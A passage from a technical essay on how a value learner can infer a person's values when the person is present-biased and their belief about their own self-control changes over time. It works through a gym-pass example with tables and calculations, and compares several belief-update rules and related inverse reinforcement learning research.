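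They prove that even with unlimited observations, a learner that knows how the person discounts and whether they are naive generally cannot infer enough about their values to work out what they should do by a long-run standard. Extending the membership example shows why. Suppose a second naive person gets 1 unit of pleasure from owning a membership, and that exercising costs them 1.5 units and brings a benefit of 1. They expect to go home, so joining looks worth 1 to them, as it does to the first person. Once they have joined, exercising also looks worth −1 to both, because the second person's benefit is discounted to 0.5 and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The two people behave identically, and would make random errors equally often, but by the long-run standard exercise is worthwhile only for the first.

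If both learned their present bias, the first person would stop joining and the second would not. A value learner could then tell them apart, but only if it allowed for their beliefs to change.

Other methods set β̂ equal to β. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) shows how to estimate present bias from choices if people predict their own behaviour correctly. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) shows how to compute a sophisticated person's behaviour over an unlimited period, which a value learner could use to infer values from behaviour.

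A recent method lets people's planning vary while their values stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred how far ahead people looked at each moment while they crossed a simulated road or overtook cars in a driving game. The method predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% in the driving game, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. However, it treats foresight as depending on the traffic, not on what the person has learned, and it does not model beliefs about future self-control.

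### The exercise pass

Suppose the gym in the earlier example offers a $60 pass that refunds $5 per visit. The charge and the refunds appear on the same later bill, so present bias doesn't affect the comparison between them. For simplicity, ignore any effect of the refunds on attendance. The pass saves money for anyone who makes more than 12 visits in the 20 days.

At first the person is fully naive. They expect to make 16 visits and get $80 back, so they buy the pass. They make 8 visits and lose $20. Some months later their β̂ has fallen to 0.6. They now expect to make 9.6 visits and get $48 back, so they decline the pass. They still value exercise as much as before and still go 8 times.

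| | When they buy the pass | When they decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual benefit of a visit | $16 | $16 |
| Actual β | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual β̂ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Visits they expect | 16 | 9.6 |
| Visits they make | 8 | 8 |
| Benefit inferred with β̂ held at 1 | Above $12 | Below $12 |
| β inferred with β̂ held at 1 | Below 0.67 | Above 0.67 |

A learner that holds β̂ at 1 assumes that the person expects to go whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The purchase implies they expected more than 12 visits, so the benefit must be above $12. When they decline the pass, the learner must conclude that the benefit has fallen below $12. Attendance hasn't changed, so β times the benefit must still be $8, and β must have risen above 0.67. The learner therefore wrongly infers both that the person now cares less about exercise and that they have gained self-control.

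This mistake could lead to bad advice. Suppose the person could sign up for a programme that made them go every day. The average cost of a visit would be $10, so the programme would be worth 20 × (16 − 10) = $120. Left to themselves, they make 8 visits at an average cost of $4, which is worth 8 × (16 − 4) = $96. The programme would leave them $24 better off. But if the benefit were $12 a visit, the programme would be worth only $40, while the 8 visits they make on their own would be worth $64. The learner estimates that the benefit is below $12, so it would advise them not to sign up.

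Estimating β̂ from the record doesn't solve the problem if the learner assumes β̂ is constant. The purchase implies that β̂ times the benefit was more than $12, and the refusal implies that it was less, so the learner has to conclude that the benefit changed. A learner that assumed both were constant would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake. With β̂ at 1, one purchase and one refusal fit best if the person was indifferent to the pass both times, which implies a benefit of $12. Each further refusal would lower the estimated benefit.

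A learner that assumes sophistication can't explain the first purchase with any value for the benefit. It assumes the person correctly forecast their 8 visits, so they should have expected $40 in refunds and a loss of $20. It would have to attribute the purchase to a mistake or to the person liking to own the pass. It could easily explain the later refusal, but would learn little about the benefit from it, because 8 visits are consistent with any benefit of $8 or more. In reality, refunds might draw people to the gym, so a sophisticated person could buy the pass as a commitment. Their attendance should then be higher while they hold it, but this person's stays the same.

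### When a fixed belief is safe

A small error in an observation model can make inferences about people's values inaccurate, but it doesn't always. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which small errors about people's biases did not lead to large errors about their values when certain conditions were likely to hold. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that many models cannot guarantee accurate inferences even if the error in the discount factor is arbitrarily small. These results are compatible because a guarantee has to cover the worst case. In the exercise example, a small error about β̂ is harmless, so the learner only needs to check that β̂ hasn't moved far.

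It can do this by occasionally asking the person for forecasts and comparing them with what the person does. If the belief is fixed, the ratio of forecast to attendance should stay roughly constant. Forecasts depend on β̂ times the benefit and attendance on β times the benefit, so with these costs a change in the benefit alters both by the same percentage. If the benefit fell from $16 to $12 while β̂ stayed at 1, the forecast would drop from 16 visits to 12 and attendance from 8 to 6. The gap would shrink from 8 visits to 6, but the forecast would still be twice the attendance. In the pass example, the forecast falls from 2 times the attendance to 1.2 times, so something other than the benefit has changed.

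The learner should compare several periods, because attendance over 20 days will often be two visits above or below 8 by chance. It should also do this separately for each person, because a steady average can hide large changes in individual forecasts, as it did in the Munich experiment.

Even if the forecast gap closes, β̂ may not have changed. The student in Heidhues and colleagues' model comes to forecast correctly by exaggerating how much fun parties are. When the gap closes, a value learner should therefore stop assuming that all the person's beliefs are fixed, but it shouldn't infer that β̂ now equals β.

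Checking the belief could also change it. Carrera and colleagues made gym members less naive by giving them information, and an app that sends people weekly reports might do the same. Even asking for a forecast may prompt someone to think about their record for the first time. The learner should ask rarely, avoid mentioning earlier results when it asks, and treat any report it gives the person as a point where the belief may have changed.

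Another warning sign is a change in commitment choices while behaviour stays the same. The learner can check whether the person renews a pass, deadline or savings plan on the same terms. A renewal is only weak evidence that β̂ is stable, because if β̂ fell from 1 to 0.8, the person would expect 12.8 visits and still buy the pass. Asking for the highest price they would pay would be more informative, because that price would fall from $80 to $64.

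A refusal is also ambiguous, because people may turn down an arrangement for reasons unrelated to self-control. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) finds that borrowers' measured present bias did not predict whether they chose structured repayment. The researchers could not tell naive borrowers from sophisticated ones, and they measured present bias with hypothetical questions about money, so this is not strong evidence about β̂. But it suggests that a value learner should not infer a change in self-knowledge from a single contract decision. It can be more confident if the person's forecasts have changed too.

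Finally, a learner can safely treat the belief as fixed only if the person stays in the same setting. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and their beliefs about those biases may differ too. Suppose the person who now has a β̂ of 0.6 at the gym starts a language course with the same range of costs and the same $16 benefit per lesson. If they are fully naive about the course, they will expect to attend 16 of 20 lessons. A learner that carried over the β̂ of 0.6 would estimate the benefit at $16/0.6, or about $26.70. If the person then attended 8 lessons, the learner would estimate β at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

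New incentives can cause the same problem even when the activity is familiar. Before relying on an old estimate, the learner should collect new forecasts and observe the person's behaviour for a few weeks. If the ratio of forecasts to behaviour has changed, it should estimate β̂ again for the new setting. If the ratio keeps changing within one setting, the learner needs a model in which the belief can change.

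## How a value learner can model a belief that changes

A value learner can let β̂ change while holding the person's values and β constant. In this model, the person carries β̂ from one period into the next and revises it based on what they did. The learner has to assume a rule for this revision, and the theories in the earlier sections imply different rules.

### The parts of the model

We can divide the record of the gym member with the exercise pass into 20-day periods. The member starts each period with some β̂, which affects how many visits they forecast and what they would pay for the pass. Each day, they go if the cost is below β times the benefit. At the end of the period, the update rule changes β̂ based on their experience, and they start the next period with the new value.

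The learner also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation given β, the current β̂ and the benefit. The table shows what each observation depends on, with typical values for a benefit of $16 and a β of 0.5.

| Observation | Depends on | When β̂ is 1 | When β̂ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in 20 days | β × benefit | 8 | 8 |
| Forecast of those visits | β̂ × benefit | 16 | 9.6 |
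| Highest price they would pay for the pass | $5 × β̂ × benefit | $80 | $48 |
| Highest cost they would accept in a binding choice about a later day | Benefit | $16 | $16 |

Real observations will scatter around these values because attendance varies by chance and people round their forecasts. Carrera and colleagues also found that many people accept commitment contracts by mistake, so the learner should give one signed contract less weight than one forecast. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the benefit, the β and the sequence of β̂s that best explain the whole record.

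A single number for β̂ is not always enough to model a belief that changes. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a study of loan contracts, describes a borrower's belief about their future discounting as a probability distribution, with β̂ as its average. It treats full naivety as the limiting case in which the borrower is certain of being patient. Someone who is certain that their β is 0.9 has the same β̂ as someone who gives an 80% chance to 1 and a 20% chance to 0.5. Both make the same forecast today, but only the second person will ever revise their belief.

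### How the update rules differ

Suppose the gym member follows Bayes' rule and starts out 99.8% sure that they have no present bias, with a 0.2% chance that their β is 0.5. They forecast 16 visits in 20 days but make 8. They are now only about 20% sure that they have no bias, so they forecast about 9.6 visits for the next 20 days. If they make 8 again, their next forecast will be 8. So even someone this confident would learn their β in only 40 days. In the pass example, the forecast took months to fall to 9.6, which is too slow for a Bayesian who pays attention.

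A person who postpones thinking about their self-control keeps forecasting 16 until they finally do it, and then forecasts 8.

Biased recall produces a slower decline that stops too early. If the person remembers 70% of their visits and half of their absences, and revises their belief every 20 days, their forecasts will fall from 16 to 12.3, 10.8, 10.1 and eventually 9.7, where they will stay however long the person belongs to the gym. This fits the pass example well, although the person could also be learning slowly and not have finished.

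Under misattribution, β̂ stays at 1, but the forecasts still come to match the visits because the person changes their mind about how unpleasant or useful exercise is.

The rules also make different predictions about changes in the person's circumstances. The table assumes that the incentive is paid later and that β is the same in the new task.

| Update rule | Forecast gap over time | Response to a new incentive | Behaviour in a new task | Effect of seeing their record |
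|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Shrinks towards zero | They overestimate it at first, and less as β̂ falls | They lapse as before, but foresee more of it | Small, because they have already counted their lapses |
| Postponed | Stays wide, then closes at once | They overestimate it until they reflect | They lapse as before, and foresee it only if they have reflected | May prompt them to reflect, which closes the gap |
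| Biased recall | Shrinks but never closes | They always overestimate it somewhat | They lapse as before, and foresee part of it | Closes the gap until they rely on memory again |
| Misattribution | Closes, although β̂ is the same | They overestimate it as much each time | They lapse as before, and are as surprised as they were the first time | None on β̂, because they already know what they did |

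None of these rules fits the gym evidence neatly. Seeing a graph of their visits had no detectable effect on members' forecasts, which counts against biased recall. But long-standing members still forecast far more visits than they made, which counts against both Bayesian learning and misattribution in which beliefs have had time to settle. Postponement fits if the graph did not make members think about why they had stayed away. People may also combine the rules, for instance by putting off the review for years and then relying on a flattering memory when they do it.

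### What the record can identify

In the pass example, the ratio of forecast visits to actual visits equals β̂/β and falls from 2 to 1.2. The learner can therefore infer that the person has become less naive without estimating how much they value exercise.

The same figures don't determine β and the benefit separately. With a benefit of $16, β is 0.5 and β̂ falls from 1 to 0.6. But a benefit of $20, a β of 0.4 and a β̂ that falls from 0.8 to 0.48 would produce the same forecasts and visits. The price the person would pay for the pass doesn't help, because it also depends on β̂ times the benefit. If the learner assumes that nobody has a β̂ above 1, the first forecast shows that the benefit is at least $16.

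A binding choice about a single later day reveals the benefit separately from the other values, all of which the learner can then work out. Since the model holds the benefit and β constant, one such choice is enough to interpret the whole record, including forecasts from months earlier. Repeating the choice from time to time would show whether the benefit is constant.

Asking people about their ideals is an easier substitute. *Sophistication about Self-Control* (2021) compares people's ideal, predicted and actual choices to find out whether they lack self-control and whether they know it. The gym member's ideal is 16 visits, since they would like to go whenever the cost is below $16. Dividing the later forecast and the actual visits by 16 gives a β̂ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Sial and colleagues have some evidence that answers about ideals contain this information. Gym members who overestimated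 their past attendance more, and who seemed more naive by other measures, had a smaller gap between their goal and their forecast. But naming an ambitious goal takes no effort, and some people will name the goal they think they ought to have.

All these calculations assume the person knows how costly their visits will be. Optimism about free time is less likely to distort forecasts made just after an ordinary week, or forecasts about a single day with a stated cost.

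### When an excuse looks like a change in values

Misattribution is the hardest case for a value learner, because the person's forecasts become accurate while their opinion of the activity becomes less accurate. A binding choice reveals only what they currently believe a visit is worth.

Suppose the gym member is fully naive and unsure how much exercise benefits them. On any day, they value a visit at the geometric mean of what they believe is typical and that day's impression, which is the correct value, $16. As in Heidhues and colleagues' model, they later forget the impression and use their wrong β̂ to infer it from how often they went.

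| | At first | Once the belief has settled |
|---|---|---|
| What they believe a visit is typically worth | $16 | $4 |
| What a visit seems worth on the day | $16 | $8 |
| Visits they forecast | 16 | 4 |
| Visits they make | 8 | 4 |
| Highest cost they accept in advance | $16 | $4 |
| Highest cost they accept on the day | $8 | $4 |
| Benefit the learner infers | $16 | $4 |
| β the learner infers | 0.5 | 1 |

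In the second column, the benefit is still $16 and β is still 0.5, but all the learner's evidence points to someone who has no present bias and does not care much about exercise. The forecasts are right, and the person accepts the same cost in advance as on the day. Asking the person would not help, because they would say that exercise does less for them than they used to think, and so would someone who had learned this from good evidence.

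New incentives can still expose the mistake, as long as the person knows what the incentives are worth. Suppose the gym takes $4 off the later bill for each visit. The person predicts they will go 8 times instead of 4, but they go only 6. If they instead receive something worth $4 to them at the gym, they predict 8 visits and make 8. The delayed reward adds 2 visits and the immediate one adds 4, so β is 0.5. The person predicted that each would add 4, so β̂ is 1.

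The learner should compare the predicted effects of the two kinds of reward instead of only checking whether predictions about one of them are right. Suppose another naive person makes 8 visits and explains this by believing that visits cost up to $40 instead of $20. They would predict the effect of the delayed reward correctly and underestimate the effect of the immediate one, and the comparison would again give a β̂ of 1. The immediate reward should be something people enjoy on the spot, such as a drink or a sauna, instead of cash.

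Even with the correct β and β̂, the learner can't yet determine the true benefit. It can infer from the 4 visits that a visit seems worth $8 to the person on the day, but recovering the true value of $16 would require a model of how the person combines beliefs with impressions. Valuations from before the belief drifted would be more useful, as would outside evidence about how exercise affects similar people.

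### Methods for people who are still learning

Several methods infer what someone values while that person is still learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated people who repeatedly chose among four slot machines without knowing the odds. An assistant saw their choices but not their winnings, and tried to infer how good each machine was. After five choices, its estimates were better if it knew the person's learning strategy than if it assumed the person already knew which machine was best. This was true for all five strategies tested. For three of them, assuming the person already knew made the estimates worse than the assistant's initial guess.

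The way people correct their mistakes can show what they are trying to achieve. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) compared a simulated learner's behaviour before and after a single improvement in a small grid world. From this they recovered a reward function that could train an observer to behave optimally, although the learner's own behaviour was still far from optimal. The method assumes that changes in behaviour are improvements. If the gym member comes to undervalue exercise and goes 4 times instead of 8, an observer using this method would take the change as evidence that going less is better for them.

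The closest precedent for a model with a changing β̂ comes from medicine. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, modelled decision-makers who act on a belief that they revise from one decision to the next. They used records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020 to infer how much weight doctors gave to eight characteristics of patients and organs. The inferred weight on two blood tests rose in the 2000s. A scoring system that relied heavily on those tests had come into use in 2002, but the method used no information about it.

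Hüyük and colleagues also ran simulations with seven kinds of decision-maker, whose true beliefs they knew. Their method estimated these beliefs more accurately than a standard one that held the belief fixed. They also tried dividing the record into five equal periods and estimating the belief separately in each. For all seven kinds, this was worse than holding the belief fixed, because each period had too little data and the separate estimates did not use the fact that a person's belief this month is usually close to last month's. A learner that estimated β̂ from scratch every few weeks would have the same problem.

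Work from 2025 and 2026 clarifies what an observer can learn from such people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider learners whose average loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer can work out which action such a learner prefers in each situation, but not in general by how much. The observer can identify the preferred action by assuming it is the learner's most recent one. This assumption would fail for the gym member, whose settled routine is not the best one for them.

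Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, prove that an outsider who can pay such learners for their actions can also find out how strongly they prefer one action to another. Raising the payment for an action until the learner switches to it does not work, because learners may respond slowly and past payments still affect what they do. A gym that tried one reward after another would face a similar difficulty, because an early reward might create a habit, or a disappointing response to it might lead the person to find a new excuse.

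Other recent methods let the values themselves change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can narrow down the possibilities by assuming that a person's rewards switch as rarely as the data allow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well an algorithm can track a reward that jumps at unpredictable times. If the gym member stopped buying the pass, methods like these would have to treat this as a change in values, because they don't represent beliefs about self-control separately.

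Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive the results of their choices. If the misperception is constant, a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another, and an observer who sees only their actions can only guess which is which. The gym member who remembers going more often than they did has the same belief about their attendance as someone with a perfect memory who goes 9.7 times on average. A value learner can tell the two apart because it also observes attendance.

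Biechy and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, in which people increasingly ignore bad results as they become more confident. An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail many times in a row, because a biased person will tend to stick with it when an unbiased person would give it up. A value learner can't reasonably make someone's workouts fail, but new incentives serve the same purpose because they create a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour.

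None of this work covers people learning about their own self-control. The people in these models are learning or misperceiving what their options are worth, and they don't have to predict whether they will keep to a plan. Hüyük and colleagues' approach could provide the structure for a model of people who do, with β̂ in place of a belief about transplants. But its accuracy with simulated doctors does not show how well it would work for β̂, and the value learner would need people's forecasts and advance choices as well as records of their behaviour.

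### When the system changes the belief

A value learner that sends a person reminders or summaries will change the belief it is estimating. The model can account for this by making the update rule depend on what the person saw as well as what they did.

Suppose a value learner in an app starts sending a monthly report to the gym member with the flattering memory, and the member's forecast falls from 9.7 visits to 8. If the learner left its own report out of the model, it would infer that the member had learned their β for good. When the reports stop, the member will rely on memory again, and their next forecasts will be about 9.0, 9.4 and 9.5. The learner might wrongly attribute this rise to a growing interest in exercise.

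Reminders can also change behaviour directly. If the person misses some visits because they forget, a reminder might raise attendance from 8 visits to 10. A learner that had the correct benefit, $16, but did not model the reminder would raise its estimate of β from 0.5 to about 0.63, although the person has no more self-control than before.

The learner can send reports at random times to measure how they affect a person's forecasts. If it sends reports only when the person seems especially naive, a later change in their forecasts might have happened without the report. Random timing avoids this problem, though effects that last for months will still carry over into periods without reports.

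*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) finds that people can absorb what an AI system tells them, and suggests that the resulting beliefs could last well beyond one decision. The wording of a summary may therefore matter as much as its figures. An app that reports "8 visits, in a busy month" gives the person an excuse along with the number, which might encourage misattribution.

Agreement between the person and the system is also weaker evidence once the person has seen the system's prediction. If an app predicts 8 visits and the person then forecasts 8, they may only be repeating what they read. The learner should ask for the person's forecast before showing its own, then test both against what the person does.

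Some researchers influence people's answers deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether showing people extra information, or training them beforehand, makes these judgements fit the model that the algorithm assumes. A value learner could similarly teach people to base their forecasts on their records. The forecasts would then be easier to interpret, but they might no longer show what people believe when deciding whether to buy a pass.

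A system may also have a good reason to change what people believe. In one version of Chan and colleagues' simulation, the assistant could either choose a slot machine itself or let the person choose. An assistant that accounted for the person's learning first tried the machines so that the person could see how they paid. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally picked the machine they seemed to prefer. Similarly, an app could suggest paying for single visits for a month before buying a pass. The person would learn how often they go, and their later choices would be better evidence of what they want.

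### The risk of a wrong update rule

An update rule is another assumption the learner can get wrong, and a wrong rule can do more harm than assuming a fixed belief. Suppose the learner assumes that the gym member is Bayesian, but the member has a flattering memory. After several months, the learner concludes that β̂ has fallen to 0.5. The gym then offers a cheaper pass for $45, which saves money for anyone who makes more than 9 visits. The member expects to make 9.7 visits, buys the pass and loses $5. To explain the purchase, the learner has to conclude that a visit is worth more than $18 to the member, or that the member likes owning a pass. A learner that had held β̂ at 0.6 would have predicted the purchase.

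Chan and colleagues tested this risk by pairing each simulated person with assistants designed for other learning strategies. Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 16 did better than when the assistant assumed the person already knew the best machine, and 4 did worse. So modeling learning usually helped in these simulations, even when the model was wrong. But many of the mismatched assistants still left the simulated people worse off than no assistant at all. The strategies were also simple and artificial, and real people may depart further from any rule a researcher writes down.

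The learner can test its update rules by fitting each one to the early part of the record and predicting the later forecasts. It should also predict those later forecasts with a fixed β̂, and with the even simpler assumption that each forecast will equal the one before it. If no update rule predicts better than both of these, the learner has no good reason to use one.

In the pass example, a Bayesian who had reached a forecast of 9.6 should soon forecast 8, while a person with a flattering memory should stay near 9.7. If forecasts vary randomly by about two visits, the learner would need about six forecasts to distinguish these cases with reasonable confidence, which could take four months for one person. A learner that serves many people could combine their records to learn which rules are common, and still estimate each person's β and benefit separately.

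A Bayesian and someone who misattributes their lapses both end up forecasting their ordinary attendance correctly, so a value learner cannot tell them apart by testing on held-out forecasts of it. The learner has to test on held-out predictions about a new incentive or a new task. Until it has such data, it can assign a probability to each learning rule and avoid advice that would be bad under either.

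The learner could also assume only that β̂ changes gradually, without a specific rule for how it changes. Hüyük and colleagues tested a version of their method that makes this assumption about beliefs, and it was more accurate than assuming a fixed belief for all seven kinds of simulated decision-maker, including one who learned everything at a single moment. However, they ran each simulation only five times. A gradual change in β̂ could explain why someone stopped buying a pass, but it would not help predict how the same person will approach a language course, because that depends on why their forecasts changed.
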